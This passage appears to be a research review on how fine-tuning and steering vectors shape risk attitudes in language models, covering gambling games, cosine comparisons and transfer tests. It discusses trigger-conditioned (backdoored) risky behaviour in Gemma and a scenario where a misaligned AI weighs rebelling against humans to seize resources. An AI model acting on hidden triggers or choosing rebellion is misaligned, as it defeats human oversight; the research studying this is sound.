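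Suppose the trigger is one of eleven tokens and all eleven have the same score q·k, so each has an attention weight of 9%. If the added vector raises the trigger's score by 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the trigger's weight rises to 85% (e⁴ is about 55, and 55/65 is 0.85). The last token then takes most of its new information from the trigger. If the trigger's value vector points towards risk, the model will be more likely to choose the risky option. Without the trigger, the added vector has no trigger score to raise, and its other effects can make the model choose the safe option.

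To test this account, the team replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those from the original model. When they did so at every layer, the trigger stopped working. The vector's effect therefore depends on which tokens the last token attends to. The experiment did not check the other half of the explanation, that the trigger's value points towards risk.

Even without a trigger, the risky-choice task is partly conditional, because the model must answer "A" to some questions and "B" to others. A constant vector can produce these answers only if the model already computes which option is riskier and the vector changes how the model uses the result. The vector from the trigger task may instead contain little that represents risk or safety, and mainly direct the model's attention to a token that does. Its cosine with a risk direction could then be low even though it controls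 risky choices.

The team could not reproduce Betley and colleagues' finding that models with a trigger can to some extent report having one. In preliminary experiments, the original model and a control model, whose choices did not depend on the trigger, reported a trigger more often than the models that had one. The team then copied the earlier set-up more closely by training the model to behave normally, rather than safely, when the trigger was absent. The control model now reported a trigger less often, but the original model still reported one as often as the trained models did. Validation accuracy was also much worse in this version. The team suggested that Betley and colleagues' result might have been luck, or that Gemma 3 12B might be too small compared with the much larger GPT-4o.

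*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which relies on the constant-vector account, notes that the effects weaken when a behaviour appears only in response to a trigger. In Gemma, they weakened in the self-reports but not in the choices, which followed the trigger almost perfectly.

### Single layers, low rank and other models

The team found the constant vector in single-layer adapters, using the best-performing layer for each task. Adapters on all layers learned the same risky or safe behaviour, but the team did not check whether they also add a constant vector, so they may work differently. On the function task, all-layer adapters fitted the training examples but almost never led the model to describe the function correctly, while single-layer adapters often did. The team thinks the smaller adapters probably avoid overfitting. Restricting training to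 one layer may therefore favour the simple, general solutions found in the experiment.

Adapters for the team's function and city tasks also produced cosines close to 1. The city task gave the model distances and compass directions from a city with a code name, and tested whether it could identify the city. The cosines may be high because all of these tasks have simple solutions, but single-layer adapters may also tend to add a nearly constant vector whatever the task. A task that a constant vector cannot solve would be a useful control. If the adapter's outputs on that task pointed in many directions, the near-constant outputs on the risk task would be more informative.

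Constant vectors can also have large effects in model families other than Gemma. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trained one vector for every layer of four Qwen and Llama models and left the original weights unchanged. The training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The paper compared the vectors with rank-4 adapters and full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training on problems from the same set.

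| Model | Before training | One vector per layer | Rank-4 adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

In the first three models, the vectors achieved 88% to 94% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and in the fourth they achieved all of it. On harder problems from another collection, the Qwen2.5-1.5B model from this experiment scored higher with the vectors than with full fine-tuning (48.7% against 40.8%). Sinii and colleagues conclude that the models could already reason this way and that the vectors only strengthened the ability. They attribute the remaining gap to the finer control of adapters, which can vary what they add from token to token. Adapters closed most of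 the gaps, but not all of them.

These experiments show that constant vectors are often sufficient, but because the method could add nothing else, they do not show that ordinary fine-tuning adds constant vectors. One vector per layer can also bring out the ability to solve mathematics problems, which is not a single attitude or concept. A vector that can make a model behave cautiously therefore does not necessarily represent only caution.

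### Traces of narrow training data

Every example in the risk-taking data rewards the same kind of choice. A model can fit such data by always favoring that kind of choice, regardless of the text. A constant shift in activations may therefore be due more to the uniform data than to how models usually learn attitudes.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined this problem in 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent with access to the average activation differences on web text identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the differences, but with 50 prompts to send to the models, identified it in 39%.

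One of the models was a Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. Its average activation difference brought out tokens such as "stocks", "options", "investments" and "high". When the difference was added at greater strength, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by promoting high-growth stocks. The shift therefore mixed an attitude to risk with the subject of the training data. Betley and colleagues' scenarios vary in subject, which may be why the Gemma vector brought out words for caution rather than for memes or money. But all their questions have two options and a one-letter answer, and a constant vector could also encode that format.

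The researchers also tested whether the shift is a form of overfitting. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the shift with the corresponding part from the original model:

h̃ = P·h_original + (I − P)·h_fine-tuned

Here P keeps only the component along the shift, and I − P keeps everything else. The three models tested had learned false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, from 40,000 synthetic documents. The replacement made all three worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift were a bias that training had applied too widely. For the third, a small Gemma 3 model, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than the effect of comparison vectors.

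If uniform data cause the shift, adding unrelated text to the training set should weaken it. Adding one unrelated document for every ten original ones reduced the traces substantially. With two unrelated documents for every original one, text from the steered models resembled the training data about as little as text from unsteered models did. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Blocking the directions of the shift during training was less effective and left much of the trace in place.

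Low-rank training and small training sets, both features of the risk experiments, seem less likely to be the cause. The traces were slightly stronger after full fine-tuning than after training with adapters, and they were weaker after training on fewer documents. However, these tests measured how easily one can read the training subject from the average difference. An average can be readable even if the difference varies a lot from token to token, so the tests do not show that full fine-tuning adds a constant vector.

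The researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, dangerous sports advice and risky financial advice, each with and without ordinary chat data. Mixing in chat data reduced the traces, but the models still gave misaligned answers to general questions almost as often. The subject of the advice mattered much more than the mixing, and financial advice had the strongest effect. A smaller shift along the same direction might be enough to change behaviour. Or the model might learn to apply the shift only in relevant contexts, in which case it would largely vanish from an average over web text. It may also be that the constant part of the shift never caused the behaviour to spread.

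Repeating the Gemma experiment with mixed data would help decide between these possibilities. If the trained model still became cautious on new kinds of question even though the adapter's output varied from token to token, that would show the attitude can spread without a constant vector. If the attitude spread less as the constant part of the adapter's output shrank, that would support the shared-direction explanation.

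The size of the problem also depends on the model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and aims, left little or no detectable trace in three Qwen and Llama models. Commercial models presumably acquire their risk attitudes mainly from such broad training, so these attitudes may not take the form of a constant shift.

### Fine-tuning on choices about time

No equivalent study of impatience appears to exist. Two papers, one by Rios-Sialer and colleagues and one by Mráz and Shenk, read and steered time preference in Qwen3 models without training them on choices. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on patient and impatient answers, but they measured its behaviour and its response to steering, not the change in its activations. So it is unknown whether training a model to make patient choices adds a constant vector to its activations, and whether any such vector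 resembles a time-horizon direction.

Researchers could use Mráz and Shenk's existing money questions to train one model to choose the later payment and another to choose the immediate one. They could then extract the vector that each model's single-layer adapter adds and compare it with the time-horizon vector, which comes from written plans rather than choices about money.

The data would first need to include some questions about debts. The later sum is usually the larger one, so without them a model could learn to pick the bigger number, as it might from the meme question. The order of the two sums would also need to be randomised, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer the second option.

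## Whether directions found in different domains coincide

If one direction explains why a disposition learned in one domain appears in others, vectors from different domains should point roughly the same way. Researchers have tested this on only a few combinations of domains. Lee and colleagues compared three gambling games. *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (Leng and Nguyen, 2025) compared gambling with waiting for money, and Bozoukov and colleagues compared risky choices with writing insecure code. None compared gambles over money with medical or career decisions, which would be the most direct test.

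### Three games with the same odds

In Lee and colleagues' slot machine, a bet wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake. Their investment game offers a 10% chance of 9 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, a 50% chance of 1.8 times, or a safe exit. The third game is a mystery wheel that pays 2, 3 or 8 times the stake on different colours and nothing on black. Its prompts omit how often each colour comes up. Every bet in the three games returns 90 cents per dollar on average, so leaving at once has the highest expected payoff.

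Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B played each game many times. They started with $100 and usually played until they quit or ran out of money. When they could choose their own bets on the slot machine, Gemma went bankrupt in 5% of games and Llama in 72%. Lee and colleagues recorded the models' activations at each decision.

### Nearly orthogonal readouts that still transfer

For each game, the team trained a logistic regression on layer-22 activations to separate rounds that ended in bankruptcy from rounds in which the model chose to stop. The cosine similarity between the weight vectors for the slot machine and the investment game was 0.04 in both Gemma and Llama. In Gemma, the wheel's vector had a cosine similarity of −0.03 with each of the other two. Two random directions in Gemma would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.017 in absolute value. The largest observed value is more than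 twice that, but 99.8% of each vector's squared length is still perpendicular to the other vector.

A readout trained on one game often works on another. Lee and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bankruptcy round scores higher than a randomly chosen stopping round. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In Gemma, the slot-machine readout reached 0.92 on the wheel, and the wheel readout reached 0.88 on the slot machine. The investment readout reached 0.75 on the slot machine and 0.83 on the wheel. Transfer was weaker in Llama, where the slot-machine readout reached 0.65 to 0.75 on the investment game, and the investment readout did slightly worse than guessing on the slot machine.

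A small example shows how two orthogonal readouts can both work. Suppose a model stores the player's balance in two of its numbers, which always rise and fall together. One readout could use only the first number, with weights (1, 0), and another only the second, with weights (0, 1). Their cosine is zero, but they rank all rounds in the same order. In general, the correlation between the scores from two readouts a and b is

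aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the numbers in an activation vary together. The correlation equals the cosine only if the numbers are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount, which is not true of real activations.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the readouts look orthogonal because noise specific to each game dominates their weights. The transfer results support this, since readouts of unrelated properties should not be interchangeable.

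Lee and colleagues built readouts from the 200 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted a habit in one game, such as betting a large share of the balance or raising that share after a loss. On other games, these readouts predicted the habit less accurately than always guessing the average. In Gemma, 56% to 68% of the top 200 features for bet size in one game are also in another game's top 200, so the failure there probably comes more from the weights than from the choice of features. In Llama, the overlap is only 6% to 14%. Even within their own game, the bet-size readouts explained only 7% to 27% of the variation.

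### A shared axis that may be the balance

Lee and colleagues then looked for a direction shared across games. They computed the difference-of-means vector between bankruptcy and stopping rounds in each of two games, took the main axis the two vectors share, and tested it on the third game. They also tried a two-dimensional shared space, and tested what remained of the third game's own vector after removing its shared component. The table shows the AUCs for Gemma; random axes reached 0.61 to 0.69.

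| Game left out | One shared dimension | Two shared dimensions | Remainder of the game's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Investment choice | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Mystery wheel | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The single axis beats random axes on the slot machine and the investment game but not on the wheel. With a second shared dimension, the result becomes positive for the wheel and negative for the investment game, so the evidence that the games share a direction depends heavily on how many dimensions count as shared. It also depends on how one computes the axis. A version that Lee and colleagues used for a plot gave 0.69, 0.59 and 0.53, none of which is above the range for random axes. The result is clearer at layer 12, where the single axis beats both random axes and shuffled labels on all three games.

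The account balance could explain the shared axes. In any game, players have little money left just before they go bankrupt, so an axis for a low balance would separate the two endings without representing any attitude to risk. When Lee and colleagues removed the balance from the activations, Gemma's shared axis scored 0.54 to 0.55, below the 0.60 to 0.66 of random axes. Llama's scored 0.66 to 0.67, compared with 0.57 to 0.65 for random axes, and the difference in the investment game was less than 0.01. The balance may also explain much of the transfer between Gemma's readouts, but Lee and colleagues did not repeat that test with the balance removed.

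Bankruptcy and stopping are also imperfect labels for risk-taking. Lee and colleagues note that a model may stop because it is cautious or because it has just had a profitable run. A direction that separates bankruptcy from stopping is therefore only a rough measure of risk-taking, and we should not expect it to be the same in every game even if the model had a single risk attitude.

### A vector that changes how much the model bets

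A vector built from the size of a model's bets avoids some of these problems. Models tend to bet a larger share of their money as the balance falls, so Lee and colleagues first predicted each bet from the balance and the round number. They then calculated the difference between the mean activations in the quarter of rounds with the highest bets relative to this prediction and the quarter with the lowest.

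They added the vector at six consecutive layers, at strengths from −3 to +3, where one unit is 3% of a typical activation's length at that layer. In Gemma, each unit raised the average slot-machine bet by 4.6% of the balance, which was 4.4 standard deviations above the average effect of 20 random vectors. Removing the vector's direction lowered the average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8%. In Llama, removing it lowered the average bet from 21.1% to 15.9%, and adding the vector at the highest strength raised bets more than random vectors did.

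Lee and colleagues tried adding and removing the sparse-feature readout of bet size, and neither had a clear effect in either model. They conclude that the model uses different directions for representing risk and for setting the bet size. In their wager experiment, Walsh and Barkett found a similar gap between what can be read from a direction and what steering with it changes.

However, another result in the same paper weakens this conclusion. Lee and colleagues also fitted a readout of the same bet-size measure to raw activations instead of sparse features. Adding this readout raised the bets from 3.4% of the balance at a strength of −2 to 20.6% at +3. This test had no random control, but the effect is large. The sparse-feature readout may therefore have failed because of how the team constructed it, rather than because reading and steering require different directions.

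The similarity between games also depends on how the vectors are built. Vectors built from bet sizes have cosines of 0.43 for the investment game and the slot machine, 0.57 for the slot machine and the wheel, and 0.67 for the investment game and the wheel. The readouts with cosines near zero come from the same model and the same three games. The two sets of cosines support different answers about whether the games share a risk direction, so a cosine means little without a description of how the researchers built the vectors.

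### Seven of ten predictions across games

Lee and colleagues next tested whether a vector from one game changes behaviour in another. In Gemma, they used a vector for bet size on the slot machine, one for making risky choices in the investment game, one for spinning the wheel instead of stopping, and a fourth derived from these three. They added each vector in each game and predicted from the cosines whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. The table shows each effect divided by the standard deviation of the effects of random vectors. Negative values are decreases.

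| Vector | Bet size on the slot machine | Risky choices in the investment game | Spins of the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-machine bets | +6.0 (predicted +) | −2.2 (predicted −) | +3.4 (not counted) |
| Risky investment choices | −2.9 (predicted −) | +3.3 (predicted +) | +0.3 (predicted +) |
| Wheel spins | +4.2 (not counted) | +3.0 (predicted +) | +0.3 (predicted +) |
| Derived from all three | −3.7 (predicted −) | +3.5 (predicted +) | −0.3 (predicted +) |

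Before the experiment, the team excluded the two combinations of slot-machine bets and wheel spins because the vectors for those two games are nearly orthogonal. Seven of the other ten effects were as predicted, below the pass mark of eight that the team had set in advance. The estimates are rough because each game had only three random vectors for comparison.

The count of seven successes overstates the transfer between games. Two of the successes come from using a vector in its own game, and two involve the combined vector, which already includes information from the game being tested. In the other three, a vector from one game had the predicted effect in another, but two of these effects are negative. Pushing the model towards larger bets on the slot machine made it choose fewer risky investments, and pushing it towards risky investments made it bet less on the slot machine.

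Even within the investment game, the vector for risky choices and the vector for large bets have a cosine of −0.67. Both behaviours count as risk-taking, so this is a serious difficulty for the idea of a single risk direction. A possible reason is that a player who picks a long shot stakes less on it. The standard deviation of the payoff is 2.7 times the stake for the 10% gamble and 0.9 times the stake for the 50% gamble, so by this measure $10 on the first is as risky as $30 on the second. A model that kept its total risk constant would bet less whenever it chose a longer shot. The vectors may then represent two ways of taking risk that partly replace each other, and neither would represent the model's overall attitude to risk.

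Lee and colleagues attribute the three failures on the wheel to a ceiling, because Gemma already spins in 82% of rounds. But the experiment also used negative strengths, and a ceiling would not have stopped those from lowering the rate. The vector for slot-machine bets changed the rate of spinning, although it was nearly orthogonal to the wheel's own vector, which had no clear effect. The wheel's own vector may therefore have been a poor one. The two excluded combinations also show that a small cosine (0.10 in absolute value) does not rule out a sizeable effect.

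Results in Llama were even weaker. The slot-machine vector raised bets on the slot machine, but the vectors from the investment game and the wheel had the opposite of the intended effect in their own games.

Kocielnik and colleagues found almost no transfer between the card task and the balloon task in their four models. A vector built from choices on the card task changed the card score by 0.85 log-odds and the balloon score by 0.12. A vector built from choices on the balloon task changed the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03.

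The way they built these vectors may explain part of the difference from Lee and colleagues' results. For the card task, they compared boards on which the model would flip many cards with boards on which it would flip few. These boards differ in the number of loss cards and the sums at stake, so the vector probably encodes how favourable the board is as well as readiness to take risks. Information about the board would be of little use in the balloon task. Comparing bold and cautious decisions on the same board, much as Lee and colleagues compared bets at similar balances, would remove that information from the vector.

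### Risk seeking and patience on one axis

Leng and Nguyen report closer agreement between directions, and across domains that differ more. They trained a sparse linear probe using contrasting prompts that elicit risk-averse and risk-seeking answers, and found a single axis that reliably orders the models' choices between lotteries. In a talk on the same work, Leng (2026) more cautiously described the axis as approximately one-dimensional. Shifting activations slightly along it changed the lottery choices in the expected direction.

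The same steering also changed how the models valued delayed rewards. Steering towards risk seeking lowered the implied discount rate, meaning the models became more patient, while steering towards risk aversion made them more impatient. According to Leng and Nguyen, the association is the opposite in humans, with more risk-averse people tending to be more patient.

Under the persona explanation, training on gambles turns the model into a generally reckless character, which would presumably be impatient as well as risk-seeking. In Leng and Nguyen's data, risk seeking and impatience lie at opposite ends of the axis, so the axis is unlikely to represent recklessness in general. If fine-tuning on risky choices moved a model along this axis toward its risk-seeking end, the model should become more willing to wait.

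If a model treats later money as uncertain, risk seeking could look like patience. This may also affect Mráz and Shenk's results. Suppose a model can have $100 now or $130 in a year, and treats the later payment as 80% likely to arrive, which gives it an expected value of $104. A risk-neutral model would choose the later payment, while a sufficiently risk-averse one would take the $100. Steering the second model towards risk could make it wait without changing how heavily it discounts delay. The link between the two attitudes would then come from the question rather than from a shared representation of risk and time.

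A preference for large sums would also produce both effects, since the gamble and the delayed payment usually offer more money than the alternative. A better test would ask the model to choose between a sure loss of $50 and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing, then compare the effect of steering on that choice with its effect on the same choice with gains instead of losses. Gambles in which the safe option has the larger number, such as a sure loss of $50 against a 50% chance of losing $40, would be uninformative because the gamble is better in every respect.

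Leng and Nguyen also tested the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. Steering towards risk made the models keep more for themselves, but the effect was weak and differed between models. They conclude that social preferences lie largely in separate subspaces. The weak effect is a useful control because it suggests that steering did not disturb every economic decision equally.

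The strength of these findings is hard to judge because the one-page conference abstract does not name the "several current LLMs" it refers to, gives no effect sizes and does not mention random vectors as a control. The abstract of Leng's talk also omits these details.

The abstracts also don't mention a separate direction for time. Researchers could build one from patient and impatient choices, compare it with the risk axis, and test whether steering along it changes lottery choices. If steering along the time direction changed lottery choices and steering along the risk axis changed discounting, that would be better evidence of a common representation than the second effect alone. Steering along the risk axis could change discounting because later payments are uncertain, even if the model had a separate direction for patience.

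### Risky choices and insecure code

Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether models have a common direction for awareness of their own learned behaviour. They trained models on risky choices from Betley and colleagues and, separately, on code with security flaws. They then asked the models about their behaviour, with questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" or whether they write secure code, and counted the answers that correctly described the training.

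After training on risky choices, Gemma-2-9B described itself correctly every time, whether the training used adapters on all layers or only a rank-1 adapter on layer 19. For insecure code, it scored 85% with the rank-1 adapter and 82% with adapters on all layers.

To compare the two domains, they trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on each and extracted three vectors from each copy: B, the adapter column that determines the direction of its output; the first principal component of the changes in activations, which is the axis along which those changes vary most; and a steering vector that they trained directly. The table shows the cosines between the two domains' vectors.

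| Risk vector | Insecure code: adapter column B | Insecure code: principal component | Insecure code: trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter column B | 0.02 | −0.27 | 0.06 |
| Principal component | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Trained vector | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Bozoukov and colleagues describe these values as near zero and conclude that the representations are specific to each domain. The average is close to zero, but −0.27 and 0.19 are each more than ten times larger in magnitude than is typical by chance in a space of several thousand dimensions.

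The table's values for B and for the principal component differ in more than sign. One pair is 0.02 and −0.27, and another is −0.12 and 0.00. They should match apart from sign, because a rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of B, so the principal component of the change should lie along B at the layer where the adapter acts. The principal components may come from other layers or from adapters of higher rank. In either case, the three methods do not seem to measure the same direction within one domain, which makes the comparison between domains difficult to interpret.

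Bozoukov and colleagues then removed from each risk vector the component it shared with a code vector and steered with the remainder. The model still described itself as risk-seeking in 92% to 100% of answers. In the reverse test, steering with the code vectors still produced a correct self-description in 82% to 87% of answers.

This test adds little to what the cosines already show. If two unit vectors have a cosine of c, removing their shared component from one leaves a vector of length √(1 − c²). With c = −0.27, the largest overlap in the table, the remainder has a length of 0.96. The edited vector is therefore almost identical to the original and should work just as well whether or not the two domains use the same mechanism later in the network. The description of the reverse test mentions removing the risk directions from the residual stream, which would be more demanding, but the main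 text describes both tests as removing components from vectors.

Steering with one domain's vectors and asking about the other domain's training is more informative. The model correctly described the code training in 18% to 22% of answers when steered with the risk vectors, and the risk training in 10% or 11% when steered with the code vectors. Each domain's own vectors produced far higher rates. Bozoukov and colleagues give no rates for the unsteered model, so the cross-domain rates could reflect slight transfer or none.

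Even a clean negative result would have limited relevance to risk attitude, because the experiment measured what the models said about themselves, not which gambles they took. Kocielnik and colleagues found that, in untrained models, the directions that change self-reports are nearly orthogonal to those that change risky behaviour, so a result about self-description may not hold for choices.

Insecure code is also not another risk domain. Writing a program with a memory leak involves no choice between a gamble and a sure thing, and someone might do it out of carelessness or malice. Under the shared-direction explanation, vectors from gambling and investing should match, but vectors from gambling and programming need not. The comparison between gambling and insecure code is more relevant to the persona explanation, and there its result conflicts with studies of emergent misalignment that found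 convergent directions after training on different harmful datasets.

### Why a low cosine does not prove separate mechanisms

Estimation error can hide a real match. Suppose each measured vector is the true direction plus independent noise, and r is the cosine between two estimates made from separate samples in the same domain. The expected cosine between domains 1 and 2 is then approximately

observed cosine = true cosine × √(r₁ × r₂)

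If the true cosine is 0.8 and both domains have an r of 0.82, the value Jalal-Kamali found for a habit of asking clarifying questions, the observed cosine is about 0.66. If r is 0.05 in both domains, the same true cosine gives an observed cosine of 0.04. Lee and colleagues' logistic readouts could have an r this low. Training each readout twice, on separate halves of the games, would show how high the observed cosine between games could be.

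Comparing vectors from different layers creates a similar problem. In Kocielnik and colleagues' models, vectors found by the same method two layers apart had a cosine of about 0.5 in absolute value, and at eight layers apart the cosine was close to that of random vectors. Bozoukov and colleagues' best layers were 19 for risky choices in Gemma and 6 for insecure code in Qwen. If the vectors they compared also came from distant layers, we would expect low cosines even for the same concept.

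Different vectors can also have similar effects. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, two vectors that both changed risky choices had a cosine of only about 0.5. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 vectors for different kinds of refusal. Cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal, but every vector changed the overall refusal rate in nearly the same way. They differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also reports several distinct directions that control safety-related refusals about equally well.

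Orthogonal vectors can change the same behaviour. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, the vectors for risk and for tool use have a cosine of −0.017, which is no larger than chance, but both made the model ask the user for help less often. This doesn't show that they share a mechanism, because the model made no tool calls in 70% of scenarios under the risk vector and may simply have stopped working properly.

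Two properties can be statistically dependent even when the cosine between their directions is exactly zero, as a proof in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) shows. For instance, if every activation has length one, a projection of 0.9 on one direction limits the projection on any orthogonal direction to 0.44. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one of two orthogonal directions can also change how strongly the other appears in later layers.

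### Why a high cosine does not prove a shared cause

Vectors from two domains may match because they share a confound. Kocielnik and colleagues built one risk vector from the instruction to take maximum risks in the card task, and another from a statement of intent to follow a gain-seeking strategy in the same task. They also built a control vector from instructions to turn over many or few cards, which do not mention risk. In all four models, the first risk vector was more similar to the control than to the second risk vector. In Llama, its cosine was 0.45 with the control and 0.38 with the second risk vector.

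The control vector also changed behaviour on the card task more than the risk instruction did. Instruction vectors from several such games could therefore have high cosines and transfer successfully even if they shared only a tendency to make the model give large numbers.

The same explanation could apply to the cosines of 0.43 to 0.67 between Lee and colleagues' bet-size vectors. Removing the effect of the balance does not remove the difference between answering "$10" and answering "$50". A suitable control would be a vector for naming large amounts unrelated to gambling, such as the number of copies to print. If removing this vector sharply lowered the cosines between games, the similarity would reflect a tendency to name large or small numbers more than an attitude to risk.

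The part that two vectors share may also be irrelevant to behaviour. At a cosine of 0.67, about 45% of each vector's squared length lies along the other. That 45% could represent the gambling setting or the format of the reply, while the remaining 55% changes the bets. The vectors would then look similar even though the model used separate mechanisms in the two games.

### Comparing effects instead of angles

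A stronger comparison measures the effect that a vector from one domain has in another. To separate the shared and domain-specific parts, researchers can split the domain 1 vector into a component along the domain 2 vector and a component perpendicular to it, then steer the model in both domains with each component, without rescaling. If the cosine between the two vectors is 0.6, the components are 0.6 and 0.8 times as long as the domain 1 vector.

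If the domains share a mechanism that depends on this direction, the parallel component should produce most of the effect in both. If the perpendicular component works just as well, the overlap does not explain the effect. Random vectors of the same lengths would show how much any push changes the answers, and the large-number vector would show how much of the change depends on the form of the reply. This confound would be less likely if the model named an amount in one domain and answered in words in the other.

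Researchers can also remove one domain's direction from the activations while the model makes decisions in the other. This is a stricter test than removing it from the steering vector, because later layers can restore a direction that was removed only from the vector. Kocielnik and colleagues did both within the card and balloon tasks. When they removed the task-instruction directions from the vectors built on the models' own choices, those vectors kept 92% of their effect on behaviour. When they removed directions of the other behaviour-changing family from the activations at every layer, the effect fell to 40%. Vectors that were almost separate where they entered the network therefore depended on some of the same directions in later layers.

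They may depend on the mechanism for answering rather than on a representation of risk. In a related test, Kocielnik and colleagues removed their twelve surface-cue directions from the activations during the questionnaires. Steering then had essentially no effect on self-reports, but it kept 99% of its effect when they removed twelve random directions instead. Removing the surface-cue directions also changed the models' answers without any steering, so it may have disrupted their ability to give ratings at all.

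## How far learned risk attitudes transfer in behaviour

Behaviour is easier to compare across domains than directions are, since researchers only need to train a model to be cautious in one setting and test it in others. The shared-direction explanation predicts that the caution will spread, but so do competing explanations. Researchers can better distinguish between them by measuring how much behaviour changes in each new setting and whether the model still takes gambles that are worth taking.

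### From hundred-dollar gambles to astronomical stakes

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. Training prizes went up to $100, and the largest test prizes were many orders of magnitude greater. In the test, the safe option stood for cooperating with humans and the risky one for rebelling. This matters for safety because a misaligned AI that is risk-averse about resources would tend to prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating over a small chance of seizing far more. Developers can only afford to train on small gambles, so the caution has to hold at much higher stakes than those in training.

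The target is a specific degree of caution called constant absolute risk aversion, with the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

for a gain of x dollars. Such an agent's certainty equivalent for an even chance of $100 or nothing is about $38.

The team trained Qwen3-8B in several ways, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reproduces three of them. It reports that supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 worked answers that calculate this utility. Tie training replaced 300 of them with questions in which two or three options are equally good. Preference optimization used 600 pairs of answers and rewarded the risk-averse answer over the risk-neutral one. The results differ somewhat between the workshop abstract and the version posted in July 2026.

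| Method | Safe choices, workshop abstract | Safe choices, July version |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.45% | about 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 65% | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 67% | about 70% |
| Preference optimization | about 46% | 52% |
| Activation steering | "performing poorly" on Qwen | 39% |

Similar effects appeared in smaller and larger Qwen3 models, in Gemma-3-12B and in Llama-3.1-8B. The learned caution also partly transferred to gambles over GPU-hours, lives saved and a user's money.

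Transfer across 98 orders of magnitude is less demanding than it sounds, because this utility function treats all gains above about $1,000 as practically equal. A gain of $1,000 is worth −0.00005, and an infinite gain is worth 0. One test question offers a choice between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 with a 14% chance of losing $70,000, and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 with a 22% chance of losing $70,000. The second option has an expected value almost 50 times higher, but the target agent rejects it because the loss is more likely. A model could answer such questions correctly by ignoring the size of the gains and choosing the option more likely to produce a gain, which works equally well for millions of dollars and for sums larger than the world economy.

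### What a constant push would look like

Suppose a model compares a safe and a risky option through an internal score s, which is positive when it leans towards the safe one. It then chooses the safe option with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so that s = ln(p / (1 − p))

The score s is the log-odds of the safe choice. In the simplest version of the shared-direction explanation, training adds a constant vector that raises s by the same amount on every question. Training did add a constant vector in Wang and colleagues' experiment on Gemma.

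Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of safe choices from 2.45% to 65%, or from −3.68 to 0.62 in log-odds. This increase of 4.30 multiplies the odds of a safe choice by 74. The same increase in log-odds changes the rate by very different amounts in models or domains that start from other rates.

| Safe choices before training | After a shift of 4.30 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2.45% | 65% |
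| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 99% |

A trained model could choose safely 89% of the time with money and 7% of the time with lives even if training had pushed it equally toward caution in both domains. Uneven percentages therefore do not by themselves show that caution barely transferred, or refute a shared direction.

How steering compares with supervised fine-tuning also depends on the scale. In the July version, steering reached 39% and supervised fine-tuning about 70%, so steering seems little more than half as effective. In log-odds, the shifts are about 3.4 and 4.7, which makes steering's effect nearly three quarters as large.

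These calculations treat an average over many questions as if it were one question, which can mislead. Suppose the log-odds of a safe choice are −1 on half the questions and −10 on the other half. The model then chooses safely 13% of the time overall. Raising the log-odds by 4.3 on every question increases that rate to 48%, which looks like a shift of only 1.8 because the model still almost never chooses safely on the second half. A proper test would record the model's probability for each answer and compare the log-odds question by question.

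Domains may also differ in how strongly they respond to the direction. If one unit of the vector shifts the log-odds by k₁ for money and k₂ for GPU-hours, training that adds c units shifts them by c·k₁ and c·k₂. The ratio of the shifts is k₁/k₂ whatever the size of c, so two training methods that both work by adding this vector to the same model should produce the same ratio. If the ratio changed with the method, that would be evidence against this explanation, as would training that made a model more cautious in one domain and bolder in another. If choices in a domain had room to shift but did not, they probably do not depend on the direction.

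### Why steering may have done worse on some models

The workshop abstract reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma and better on Llama. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* cites Turner and colleagues for the method, activation engineering, which steers a model with the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts. Steering with these difference vectors is often unreliable.

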